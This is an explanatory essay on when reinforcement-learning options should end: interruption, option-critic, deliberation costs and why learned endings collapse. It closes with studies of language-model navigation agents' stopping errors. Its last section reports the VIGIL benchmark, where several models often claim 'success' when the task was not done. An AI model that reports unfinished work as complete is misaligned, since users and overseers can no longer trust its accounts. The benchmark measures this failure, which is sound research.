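Suppose the termination function ends the robot's option by mistake, two steps before the doorway. The policy over options then takes control and can start the same option again, so the robot keeps walking. An error rate of 2% per step would ruin most 50-step routes if the robot used a stop action. The same rate would wrongly end an option about once per route, and each time the robot would only need to choose the right option again.

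Failing to end is the more serious error for an option, because the policy over options can't intervene while the option runs. If someone has locked the door, a robot whose option ends only at the doorway will push against the door until the step budget runs out. A stuck door can cause the same problem. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a ready-made door-opening skill that might fail because the door needs an unusual push and jiggle.

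One remedy is a timeout, which ends the option after a set number of steps. A termination function that depends only on the current state can't do this, so Sutton and colleagues also allow termination to depend on everything that has happened since the option started.

An agent that uses options must still decide when to end the whole task. The kitchen robot's policy over options has to choose the stop action at the right moment, and that choice is as hard to undo as before.

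### Letting an option run to its end

In *call-and-return* execution, the agent picks an option, follows its sub-policy until the termination function ends it, and then picks another. The agent makes fewer high-level decisions this way, which can make planning much faster.

Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, where the agent had two options in each room, one for each doorway. Their planning method worked outwards from the goal in rounds. With single moves, the area with accurate values grew by one cell per round. With the doorway options and a goal in one of the doorways, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

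When the goal was moved to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, because none of them ended there. The agent also needed single moves for the last few steps. An option can therefore work as designed and still end in the wrong place for the task.

### Switching before the option ends

The agent doesn't have to wait for the termination function. Suppose the robot is crossing a room towards the north doorway and could also head for the south doorway. Two values matter here:

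- Q(s, o) is the expected discounted reward from state s if the agent continues with option o until it ends and then follows its policy over options.
- V(s) is the expected discounted reward if the agent chooses a new option now. It is the average of the options' Q values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one.

Under *interruption*, the agent ends its current option whenever Q(s, o), the value of continuing it, is less than V(s), the expected value of choosing again under its policy. Suppose a robot is heading north. If continuing north is worth 5.0, heading south is worth 6.0, and the policy would choose each with equal probability, V(s) is 5.5. Since 5.0 is less than 5.5, the robot ends its current option and chooses again.

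Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting in this way never lowers the value of any state. The proof compares the original plan with one that allows interruption only during the first option and then follows the original plan. Without an interruption, both plans give the same return. If the agent interrupts in state s, its expected return from there is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). The same argument then applies to the second option, the third and so on, until the agent can interrupt every option. The value of a state rises if the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption from it.

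The theorem has three main conditions. The values must be correct for the original plan, at least wherever the agent interrupts. The sub-policies and the policy over options must stay the same. The policy over options must choose based only on the current state.

Interruption improves the plan but may not make it the best possible. Unlike the continuation value in optimal stopping, Q is calculated as if the agent will stay with the option until it ends, even if a good moment to switch comes earlier.

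For example, suppose an agent is heading to a doorway and must take one more step before it can start a shortcut option. Continuing to the doorway is worth 5.0, switching to another option now is worth 5.5, and taking the step and then the shortcut is worth 5.8. An agent that interrupts whenever it can will switch now and miss the shortcut, but it still does better than an agent that never interrupts.

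### How much interruption gains

In the original illustration, the agent had to cross an open area in as few steps of 0.01 units as possible. Each of its seven options headed straight for a landmark, ended on arrival, and could start only within a certain distance of that landmark. The best plan that ran every option to its end took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent could turn towards the next landmark before it reached the current one, and it took 474 steps. The shortest possible route took 425, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 extra steps.

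Another task was to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the mass to rest at position 1, and another could take it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. Under call-and-return, the mass had to come almost completely to rest at position 1 and then speed up again, so the task took over 200 steps. With interruption, it took 121. The first option's termination function was accurate for its own sub-task, but the overall task didn't require a stop at position 1.

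Interruption can also help when conditions change while an option is running. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues (1998) simulated a plane that had to observe several sites and return before it ran out of fuel. Clouds could cover a site or clear while the plane was on its way. Using one option per destination reduced the planning problem from about 24 billion combinations of state and action to fewer than a million combinations of state and option. Over 100 simulated missions, the plane received significantly more reward with interruption than when it always continued to the site it had chosen.

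*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) shows that the theorem also holds for agents that maximize their average reward per step. In the paper's test, an agent whose options led only to doorways earned more reward per step when it could stop an option partway between doorways.

### When the values are wrong

These guarantees depend on correct values. If the robot estimates that choosing again is worth 5.5 when it is really worth 4.5, interrupting loses 0.5 instead of gaining 0.5. Small errors may not matter much. In preliminary experiments with the plane, Sutton and colleagues used crudely learned values and got almost the same results as with exact ones.

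The danger is greater for an agent that is still learning, because its policy over options sometimes needs to try options it knows little about. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, studied a rule that ends an option only when the current estimates don't favour continuing. If the running option looks best, the agent continues it and never tries the alternative, so it can't correct an estimate of the alternative that is too low. An agent that stops its episodes too early has the same problem. Liu and Jing proved that, in some cases, the reward lost under this rule grows in proportion to time, while the loss for an agent that chooses again at every step grows only logarithmically. They also give a case where the rule does better, because it keeps the agent from trying an option that is worse.

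### Endings set by a designer

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) describes three ways to obtain options. A designer can supply complete options and let the agent learn only how to choose among them. The designer can instead specify goal states and let the agent learn how to reach them. Or the agent can learn everything from the reward for the overall task.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the approach in the four rooms, using specified goal states. They gave each option a reward of 1 for ending at its target doorway and 0 for ending at the other doorway or elsewhere outside the room. The agent learned the moves by Q-learning, but the places where each option could end stayed fixed.

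With this approach, the designer specifies where an option should end, so it is easy to check whether it ended correctly. The agent can also practise leaving the room without knowing what it will do next. But someone has to choose useful subgoals, and Sutton and colleagues left open where these should come from. The moving-mass example also shows that a sensible-looking subgoal can slow the agent down.

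### Learning an ending from the task's reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removed the need for subgoals. Its agent learns the sub-policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together from the task's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options.

To learn a termination function, the agent needs to know how changing β would change its expected reward. When it arrives in state s with option o running, the option ends with probability β(s) and otherwise continues. The *value on arrival* is therefore

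U(s, o) = (1 − β(s)) Q(s, o) + β(s) V(s).

The *advantage* of the running option, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s), measures how much better it is to continue than to choose again. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, use it to write the same value more simply:

U(s, o) = Q(s, o) − β(s) A(s, o).

In the earlier robot example, Q is 5.0 and V is 5.5, so the advantage is −0.5. U is 5.1 when β is 0.2, 5.3 when β is 0.6, and 5.5 when β is 1. Each increase of 0.1 in β adds 0.05 to U.

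In practice, the agent adjusts β through the parameters of a formula or neural network. Let θ be one of these parameters. Differentiating the definition of U with respect to θ gives

∂U/∂θ = −A × ∂β/∂θ + (1 − β) × ∂Q/∂θ + β × ∂V/∂θ.

The term with A is the effect of changing the probability that the option ends in the current state. The other two terms appear because θ also affects when options end in later states.

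To work out those later effects, note that Q is the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected U on arrival in the next state. The derivative of Q is therefore γ times the expected derivative of U there. V is an average of Q values, so its derivative expands in the same way. Each expansion produces another term with A, one step further into the future. Adding all these terms gives the *termination gradient theorem*:

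∂(expected reward)/∂θ = −Σ w(s, o) × ∂β/∂θ × A(s, o).

The sum is over every pair of state s and running option o. The weight w(s, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s with o running, and discounting makes later arrivals count for less.

The derivation assumes that every option can start anywhere and that θ affects only the termination functions. The termination function must also output a probability that changes smoothly, as the stopping network of Becker and colleagues does.

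The agent doesn't have to compute the weights. It updates θ each time it arrives in a state, so states it visits often automatically have more influence:

θ ← θ − α × ∂β/∂θ × A(s, o),

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. A negative advantage raises the probability of ending, and a positive advantage lowers it.

Suppose the robot's θ is a score that a sigmoid function turns into the probability β. The slope ∂β/∂θ is then β(1 − β), or 0.16 when β is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.25, the score rises by 0.25 × 0.16 × 0.5, or 0.02, and β rises from 0.200 to about 0.203. If the values stayed the same, β would pass 0.5 after about fifty updates. If Q had been 6.0 instead of 5.0, the advantage would have been +0.5, and β would have fallen to about 0.197.

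Interruption compares the same two values but ends the option as soon as the advantage is negative, whereas the gradient gradually makes ending it more likely. The gradual change gives the agent time to improve its estimates, but they can still be wrong, and the sub-policies keep changing while the agent learns. The interruption theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that each update is an improvement.

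### What option-critic's first experiments showed

Bacon and colleagues first tested their method, option-critic, in the four rooms. The goal stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random place in the lower right room. The agent's moves failed a third of the time. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered from the change faster than two methods that used only single actions. It had also learned the original task about as fast as they did, although it had to learn its options from scratch.

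With four or eight options, the learned options were more likely to end near doorways, the places Sutton and colleagues had chosen by hand, even though nothing in the reward favoured ending an option there.

The pattern did not appear in a later test with a different layout of rewards. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, trained a version of option-critic with four options in a similar grid that had two nearby goals and a more valuable one further away. The options' termination areas overlapped, and one option had none. The researchers suggested that the gradient had lowered that option's termination probability wherever its advantage was positive.

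The faster recovery doesn't show that learning when to end an option was useful either, because having several sub-policies to choose from could help even if the options ended at random. Liu and Jing tested this by comparing agents that learned when to end options with agents whose options were forced to end after one step. In a version of the four rooms with a reward of −1 per step, both needed about 963 steps on average with a single option. With eight options, the agent with learned endings needed 117 steps and the one with forced endings needed 122, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

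Liu and Jing attribute the improvement to redundancy. More options made it less likely that every sub-policy had settled on a wrong move in the same place. With the original reward, learned endings helped agents with two options but hurt those with eight.

Option-critic also worked on larger problems. In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, it learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes, whether the set contained two, three or four options. Bacon and colleagues also tested it with eight options on four Atari video games. In three of the four games, it outscored DQN, an earlier deep reinforcement learning method that chooses single actions. In a separate run of the game Seaquest with only two options, one specialized in moving up and the other in moving down.

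These results show that an agent can learn options and a task together without performing worse, but the comparison with DQN can't separate the effect of the endings from that of the extra sub-policies. In the Atari games, training tended to shorten the options, so Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage to keep an option running when it was almost as good as the alternatives.

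## Why do learned termination functions collapse?

Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage because option-critic tends to lose its options during training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways this happens. The options can shrink to a single step each, so the agent chooses again before every action, or one option can stop ending and take over the whole task. In both cases, the agent is back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

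A collapsed agent can still earn as much reward as any other, but it loses the advantages options were supposed to bring, such as fewer decisions, faster planning and behaviour it can reuse when the goal moves.

### Why reward does not favour long options

If an agent can observe the full state, the best policy that picks one action at a time earns as much reward as any plan. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the reason options trained only for reward tend to disappear. A long option can at best match that policy, and it does worse if it runs past a point where the agent should have changed course.

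The termination gradient also pushes towards ending. It raises β, the probability of ending, when the advantage Q − V is negative, and lowers β when the advantage is positive. Suppose the policy over options always picks the option with the highest value. V is then that highest value, and the running option can't be worth more than the best one:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′) ≤ 0,

where the maximum is over all options o′. The advantage is zero while the agent runs the best option and negative otherwise. So β rises whenever another option looks better, and nothing brings it down again.

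Noise in the estimates is enough to cause this drift. Suppose a robot is heading for the north doorway, and heading north and heading south are both worth 5.5. Each estimate is wrong by 0.5, too high as often as too low. A quarter of the time, north looks worth 5 and south looks worth 6, so the advantage is −1 and β rises. The rest of the time the advantage is zero. β therefore climbs towards 1, although the robot gains nothing by switching. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) names such noise as one cause of the collapse.

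A little exploration hardly changes the result. If the policy picks at random between two options 10% of the time and takes the better one otherwise, it picks the better one 95% of the time. With estimated values of 6 and 5, V is 5.95, so the advantage is +0.05 for the better option and −0.95 for the worse one. The push towards ending the worse option is 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing the better one.

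The weak push can still drive β slowly towards 0 if the same option looks better on every visit, and that option then ends up running throughout. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), only the option that currently looks best in a given state gets updated, so the others don't improve and a single option eventually dominates the task.

### A charge for every switch

Harb and colleagues argued that long options are useful because choosing an option takes computation. An agent may need to run a large network or a simulator to pick its next option, while following one it has already picked takes little computation. They therefore penalized the agent by a *deliberation cost*, η, each time an option ends.

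Longer options spread this charge over more steps. If an option continues with the same probability κ at every step, the charge averages (1 − γκ)η per step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the average charge per step is η for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.11η for an option with a 90% chance of continuing at each step.

To see how the charge affects learning, start from the value on arrival in a state, which was U = Q − βA. The option ends with probability β, so the expected charge is βη. Subtracting it gives

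U = Q − βA − βη = Q − β(A + η).

The rest of the earlier derivation stays the same, with A + η in place of A:

∂(expected reward after charges)/∂θ = −Σ w(s, o) × ∂β/∂θ × (A(s, o) + η).

η therefore acts as a margin. If the robot's advantage is −0.5, the original gradient makes ending more likely. With η at 0.6, A + η is +0.1, so the gradient makes ending less likely. The alternative has to be better by more than 0.6 before the robot learns to switch. The margin also protects against noise. In the example with two equally good options, the advantage averages −0.25, so any η above 0.25 would reverse the drift towards ending.

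This penalty has the opposite effect to the house seller's fee, because the agent incurs it for ending rather than for continuing. If the penalty is too high, the agent avoids it by running one option throughout.

Harb and colleagues tried two ways of counting the penalties for switching. In one, the agent's values include all the penalties it expects later. In the other, the agent learns its values from the game's reward alone and adds η only when it updates β, as Bacon and colleagues had done with their 0.01. With this simpler method, the agent can't take into account that switching once now might avoid several switches later.

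They tested both on four Atari games. The table shows final scores for the simpler version.

| Charge η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Without a charge, the options soon ended at every step. Scores in all four games peaked at a charge of 0.02 and fell at 0.03. The other version, which counts later charges, was more erratic. In Asterix it scored 700 with a charge of 0.01, 8,700 with 0.025 and 2,450 with 0.03. The scores come without margins of error, so some of this variation may be chance.

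The gains are also measured only against option-critic without a charge. Harb and colleagues built on A3C, a method without options. Its published scores are higher than those of their best simple version in three of the four games, although the A3C scores come from different starting positions.

The clearest success was in where options ended in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. With a penalty for switching options, the agent kept the same option along a path and ended it mostly at intersections, where it had to choose which path to take.

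The right η is hard to find because it depends on the size of the rewards. An η of 0.02 is large if the options differ in value by 0.01 and negligible if they differ by 10. Klissarov and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained agents with two options to move simulated bodies. A nonzero η improved learning on most tasks, but the improvement did not grow in proportion to η. They thought this was because returns differ between tasks and change as the agent learns, and they suggested learning η instead of setting it by hand.

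They also found that options help more in some tasks than others. They built a task in which a hopping robot had to jump over slippery blocks or slide across them, and only the agent with options got past the blocks. In the standard movement tasks, the agent used one option only at the start, to gain speed, and the other for nearly the whole episode.

### Ending in a predictable place

Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the reward from the termination function's training altogether. The sub-policies still learn from reward, but the termination function learns to make each option end in a predictable place. The measure of unpredictability is the *entropy* of the final state:

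H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of the option's runs that end in state x. With logarithms to base 2, an option that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits. One that ends there 90% of the time and in one other place 10% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and one that ends equally often in four places has 2 bits.

The method measures the entropy of where runs end, taking all starting points together. If it measured each starting point separately, an option that ended immediately would be perfectly predictable, because it would always end where it started. Across all starting points, such an option ends in as many places as it begins, so its entropy is high and the method discourages it.

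To learn from a run, the agent compares each state it passed with the state where the option ended. Suppose 40% of an option's runs end at the doorway and 5% in a corner. If a run passes the doorway and ends in the corner, the main term of the update is ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1, which raises β at the doorway. If a run passes the corner and ends at the doorway, the term is −2.1, which lowers β in the corner. A second term adjusts for where the run began. Endings therefore concentrate where the option already ends often.

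The objective gives a perfect score to any option that always ends in the same place, whether or not that place is useful. It also makes sense only if the option eventually ends. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see options that never ended, but they left open how to guarantee in general that options end.

They compared their method with option-critic plus a deliberation cost, in a version of the four rooms where the goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes and the options could not observe its location. With their method, options were likely to end in small areas and unlikely to end elsewhere. With the deliberation cost, β tended to settle at 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, so the cost had not prevented either kind of collapse.

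Their method also learned faster on average. But the average covers every setting they tried, including poor choices of η, and the deliberation cost is sensitive to η. It might have done better with a carefully tuned value.

Another test used the options for planning, with ten rounds of calculation for every possible goal. Options with more predictable endings generally gave better plans. The options learned with a deliberation cost gave only slightly better plans than single actions did. The termination critic's options did about as well as the better sets of options aimed at randomly chosen places, so a designer could have matched them by picking a few definite endpoints.

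Predictability also doesn't require the options to differ. If four options all end at the same doorway, each has a perfect score. Kanagawa and Kaneko therefore trained endings to maximize the *mutual information* between the option and its final state, given the starting state:

I = H(final state | start) − H(final state | start, option).

The first term is large when the options together reach many places, and the second is small when each option is predictable. Four equally likely options score 2 − 0 = 2 bits if each ends at a different doorway, and 0 bits if they all end at the same one.

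In practice, the agent trains a classifier to guess which option produced a run, given the run's first and last states. It then raises β in states where stopping would have made the option easier to identify than the actual final state did. This avoids predicting the probability of every possible final state, which is difficult when there are many.

Even so, the objective doesn't guarantee long options. In an open part of a grid, four options that each take one step in a different direction would also score 2 bits.

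Kanagawa and Kaneko tested their InfoMax agent in a grid with two nearby goals and a better one further away. It found the best goal in most of ten trials, while an agent without options never did. They also tested option-critic with its original termination objective and all their other improvements. This agent found the best goal only occasionally, which suggests that the new termination objective helped. In a simulated billiards task with moving goals, however, the option-critic agent did as well as the InfoMax agent, so the other improvements were enough there.

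Kanagawa and Kaneko left the termination critic out of their comparisons because they could not reliably reproduce its published results with their own code. The evidence for predictable endings therefore comes mainly from the original experiments.

### Do the endings contribute anything?

All these repairs assume that an agent will do better if its options end at better times. Liu and Jing questioned this assumption. Their agents did almost equally well when their options had to end at every step.

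The running option is never worth more than the best one. If an option ends whenever continuing is worth no more than choosing again, and the agent uses the same values for both decisions, the option ends at every step. When the option that ended was the best one, the agent picks it again and behaves as if it had no termination function.

The termination function can also block exploration if the agent explores only when choosing options. In one of Liu and Jing's examples, a good option gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, while a poor option always gives 0.5. With probability 1/16, the good option gives 0 on its first two tries, so its estimated value is 0. The exploration rule would have the agent try it again, but the agent never gets to choose, because the termination rule compares 0.5 with 0 and keeps the poor option running forever.

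Their main experiment used the four rooms, which have 104 free cells. They tested five conditions, one without random disturbances to the agent's moves and four with them. They trained 350 agents in each setting for 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. They then froze the agents, switched off exploration within the options and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal exactly. The table shows the results with a reward of −1 per step.

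| Training | 1 option | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned endings | 962.5 | 821.4 | 377.2 | 117.4 |
| Options end at every step | 963.2 | 822.3 | 384.4 | 122.5 |
| Options end at every step, 10% random actions within options | 36.5 | 45.2 | 55.1 | 85.0 |

Forcing the options to end made no measurable difference with two or four options either. Adding random actions during training greatly reduced the number of steps the agent needed. A single option trained this way needed fewer steps than eight options trained without random actions, and adding more options made the agent slower.

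Liu and Jing trace the original problem to the sub-policies, which settle on an action too quickly, a failure they call *policy necrosis*. With option-critic's original settings, the agent multiplies each advantage by 250 before turning it into action probabilities. If four actions start out equally likely, a single estimated advantage of 0.032 raises the chosen action's probability to about 99.9%. The agent then almost never tries the others, so it is unlikely to discover that it chose badly.

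They could detect it because the grid is small enough to work out the right moves in every cell. Under the strongest disturbance, a typical option had settled on a wrong move in 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. The share of cells where every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. The options were wrong in somewhat different cells, so eight of them were about as likely to all be wrong as six independent options would be (0.59^6 is about 4%).

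Liu and Jing also tried repairing agents partway through training, using the original reward of 1 at the goal. After 500 episodes, they copied each single-option agent and trained one copy as before and the other with 10% random actions. At the end, the copies trained as before needed 306.7 steps on average, while those trained with random actions needed 55.4, and all 350 agents improved.

Under this original reward, learned endings reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing's explanation is that an agent with more options has more exploring to do, so a rule that blocks exploration harms it more. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, while the agents were still exploring, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

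The study is limited to one family of algorithms on one small floor plan, and its test for necrosis requires knowing the right moves. The researchers also trained neural networks in two continuous versions of the rooms. More exploration within the options helped there too, but the effect of learned endings was unclear. With eight options, learned endings reduced the number of steps by 29% in one version and increased it by 16% in the other, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

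The main comparison is also hard to interpret. If the learned termination probabilities had already drifted close to 1, both groups of agents were choosing an option afresh at almost every step, so we would expect similar results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that option-critic's improvement doesn't come from long options, but it doesn't test whether well-chosen long options would help.

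### Charging for what a switch would lose

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, took up the problem of choosing η. Their charge depends on the state and the running option:

C(s, o) = max(0, Q(s, o) − the highest Q among the other options).

This is the value the agent would lose by switching to the next best option. If heading north is worth 6 and heading south is worth 5, this value is 1 while the robot heads north and 0 while it heads south.

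This corrects the imbalance that made β rise. If the agent always picks the best option, the original advantage is 0 for north and −1 for south, so the gradient can only make ending more likely. Ammoura and colleagues replace it with C + γA, which is +1 for north and −0.99 for south. The probability of ending now falls for the better option about as fast as it rises for the worse one. In the earlier example with two equally good options, the noise would nearly cancel out.

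Ammoura and colleagues train the charge separately to match the gap in value, because if the agent learned it by maximizing its reward after charges, the best charge would always be zero. The values include the charges, so each is learned from the other while both keep changing, and the researchers have not proved that this process converges.

They compared five methods in the four rooms, training each one ten times. One was a 2025 method by Leal and colleagues, which applies a smaller penalty the longer an option has been running. Every trained agent always reached the goal.

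| Method | Steps to the goal | Average length of an option |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 26.6 | 1.5 steps |
| Fixed charge, 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 steps |
| Fixed charge, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 steps |
| Charge that falls with duration | 68.7 | 27.3 steps |
| Charge based on lost value | 19.1 | 3.0 steps |

The longest options produced by far the longest routes, so making options last is a poor goal in itself. The new method found the shortest routes, but its options lasted only three steps, far too few to cross a room. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that the options had specialized in different tasks.

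The method's largest advantage came when the task changed. In Pinball, the researchers moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the new penalty reached the goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed penalty and 15% for one that falls with duration. When an old option stops leading to the goal, its estimated value drops, and so does the new penalty for leaving it. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points.

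The Pinball tests included neither option-critic without a charge nor agents whose options end at every step. An agent that chooses again at every step has no old option to abandon, so it might have adapted just as quickly.

### What could still justify a learned ending

The case for learning when to end an option is weak if the agent has one fixed task and its only objective is reward. In theory, such an agent gains nothing from long options, and it gained nothing measurable in Liu and Jing's most careful comparison. Someone who wants a higher score from option-critic should first make sure its sub-policies explore enough.

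Liu and Jing's argument applies only to endings trained for reward, and they leave open whether adding a deliberation cost or a predictability objective prevents the problem. Both give the agent a reason beyond the reward to keep an option running. A deliberation cost makes sense when choosing an option takes a lot of computing time, but Harb and colleagues reported game scores rather than computing time saved. Predictable endings make sense when the agent will reuse its options for new goals, and the planning results support this, although a designer could have set equally good endings by hand.

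A fair test would use tasks that change and would count the effort of choosing an option. It would compare an agent that learns when to end its options with one whose options end at every step, and let both explore enough within their options. None of these studies combined all four conditions.

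## Do language-model agents make the same stopping mistakes?

A language model that steers a robot through a simulated building has to decide when to stop, as earlier navigation agents did, often on the same routes. The navigation systems below are *zero-shot*, meaning that the researchers did not train the model to navigate, although its developer may have. Their mistakes are therefore less likely to come from a shortage of stop labels, which made the Touchdown agent keep walking.

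### One model under two sets of rules

In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 episodes of the continuous version of Room-to-Room, with a budget of 100 actions. An accepted stop depends on both the model and a surrounding program, the workflow. Separate calls to the model plan the task, assess progress, propose an action and judge whether the robot has arrived. The workflow selects the input to each call, restricts some moves and runs its own checks before it accepts a stop.

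| How the episode ended | Within 3 m of the goal | Further away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted stop | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Out of steps | 8 | 21 | 29 |

The reported success rate of 52% counts all 26 episodes that ended near the goal. Under the 2018 working group's rule, which requires the agent to stop, it would be 36%.

When the system stopped, it was usually right, and its three wrong stops were only 3.0 to 4.1 metres from the goal. Its main problem was failing to stop. It came within 3 metres of the goal in 31 episodes, but only 18 of those (58%) ended with an accepted stop there. In one of the other 13, the robot ran out of steps 0.68 metres from the goal, and the model's last decision was to move forward.

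The small budget explains part of this. AlphaNav took about 94 actions per episode on average and could take up to 500. More than half of the Astra system's actions were turns, which left about 36 forward moves, or 9 metres, per episode. Some of the 29 episodes that ran out of steps might have ended in a correct stop with more steps. The workflow might also have rejected correct stops, but Dai and colleagues ran only one configuration, and ran it once, so they can't tell whether its checks helped or hurt.

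*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model far more freedom. One tool returned a camera image, and the other carried out moves or a stop. The model decided when to use each within a budget of 500 actions, and no other program reviewed its stops. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 75.7% success rate over three runs on the 100 episodes from which Dai and colleagues had taken their 50. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.3%, and a human tester with the same tools in 94%.

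These two studies differ in budget, camera and program, so comparing them can't show how much the workflow's checks mattered. Their runs ended very differently, though. The next table compares AlphaNav, which was trained for navigation, with the Astra system and with one run of Opus 5.5 that Zhou and colleagues examined in detail. An Astra run counts as a success only if the system stopped.

| Agent | Succeeded | Stopped in the wrong place | Ran out of steps |
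|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaNav | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with the workflow | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with two tools | 82% | 18% | 0% |

### Stopping at the wrong landmark

All 18 of Opus 5.5's failures ended with a stop that the model chose, seven of them within the first 100 actions. In 13 of the 18, the agent had never come within 3 metres of the goal, so these were premature stops. Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause:

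- In seven, the agent chose the wrong object or the wrong branch when several fitted the directions.
- In five, it followed roughly the right route but stopped at the wrong point.
- In four, it didn't find an expected landmark and kept widening its search.
- In two, it got stuck on obstacles that the simulator did not report.

In one of the seven, the directions mentioned glass information panes, and the agent stopped at the first glass display case it saw, with 444 actions left. In one of the four long searches, it followed a red carpet past the goal and wrote that it might have gone too far, but kept going and stopped beside the wrong fire extinguisher, 34 metres from the goal. Like AlphaNav, this agent got lost more often than it stopped just short. A separate copy of Opus 5.5 sorted these failures, and no person independently checked its work.

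The strongest models are much better than earlier agents at stopping once they are close. The table again shows SR divided by the oracle success rate (OSR), both averaged over three runs.

| Model | OSR | SR | SR as a share of OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.3% | 49.0% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.3% | 70.7% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.7% | 83.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.7% | 82.3% | 97% |

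The share was 96% for people following the original Room-to-Room directions. By this measure, the two best models rarely walk past the goal without returning to it. Most of their remaining stopping errors are premature stops, which the measure doesn't count.

Another zero-shot system made both kinds of error often. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-LaViRA*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose a direction or a stop, and a smaller model to pick a point in the camera image to head for. They ran 1,800 trials across six benchmarks, and 697 failed. In 136 of these, the agent gave a wrong answer to a question about what it saw. The other 561 were navigation failures:

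| Failure | Trials | Share of navigation failures | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early at the wrong target | 319 | 57% | 11.0 m |
| Reached the goal but did not stop there | 172 | 31% | 3.7 m |
| Came near but ended short | 48 | 9% | 4.1 m |
| Wandered and got lost | 22 | 4% | 9.5 m |

The agents that stopped early had walked only about 12 metres. Those that missed a stop ended on average just outside the usual 3-metre limit, so some of them may have recognized the goal but misjudged the distance. Ding and colleagues assigned these categories using fixed rules based on distances and path lengths. These rules can show that an agent stopped far from the goal, but not what it mistook for the goal.

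Missed stops were most common in object search, at 17% of trials on HM3D-OVON and 10% on a second benchmark. The simulated drone came close to its target in 67.3% of flights (OSR) but succeeded in only 40.0% (SR), or 59% of the flights that came close. Ding and colleagues explain that a drone flying high can pass over its target without seeing details on the ground clearly.

### Scoring the report separately from the result

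A navigation agent's stop action contains no message, but in VIGIL, a benchmark that Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Done, But Not Sure*, an agent must end each episode with a report. The agent works in a simulated house on tasks such as finding an object, opening a refrigerator or checking whether a microwave is open. It sees only a first-person camera image and isn't told whether its actions worked. Its report gives a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed", and a short explanation. A program compares the status with the true state of the house.

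Each episode gets two scores:

- W is 1 if the house meets the task's condition at the end, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 if W is 1, the agent's last action was a report, and that report matches the true state.

If an agent turns on the right lamp and then wanders until its budget runs out, W is 1 and B is 0. VIGIL calls this *no report*. A *false report* gives a status that doesn't match the true state, such as a claim of success when the lamp is still off.

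Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes. The table shows five of the models. One of its last two columns covers only episodes in which the agent met the condition, and the other covers only those in which it did not.

| Model | W | B | Condition met, no report | Condition not met, "success" reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 0.7% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 4.2% | 59% |
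| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 50.4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 1.4% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 87% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B met the condition about equally often, but their B scores differ by almost 20 points. InternVL3.5-38B met the condition in 399 episodes but ended 201 of them without a report. After first meeting the condition, it mostly kept moving around, which is the same mistake earlier navigation agents made when they missed a stop.

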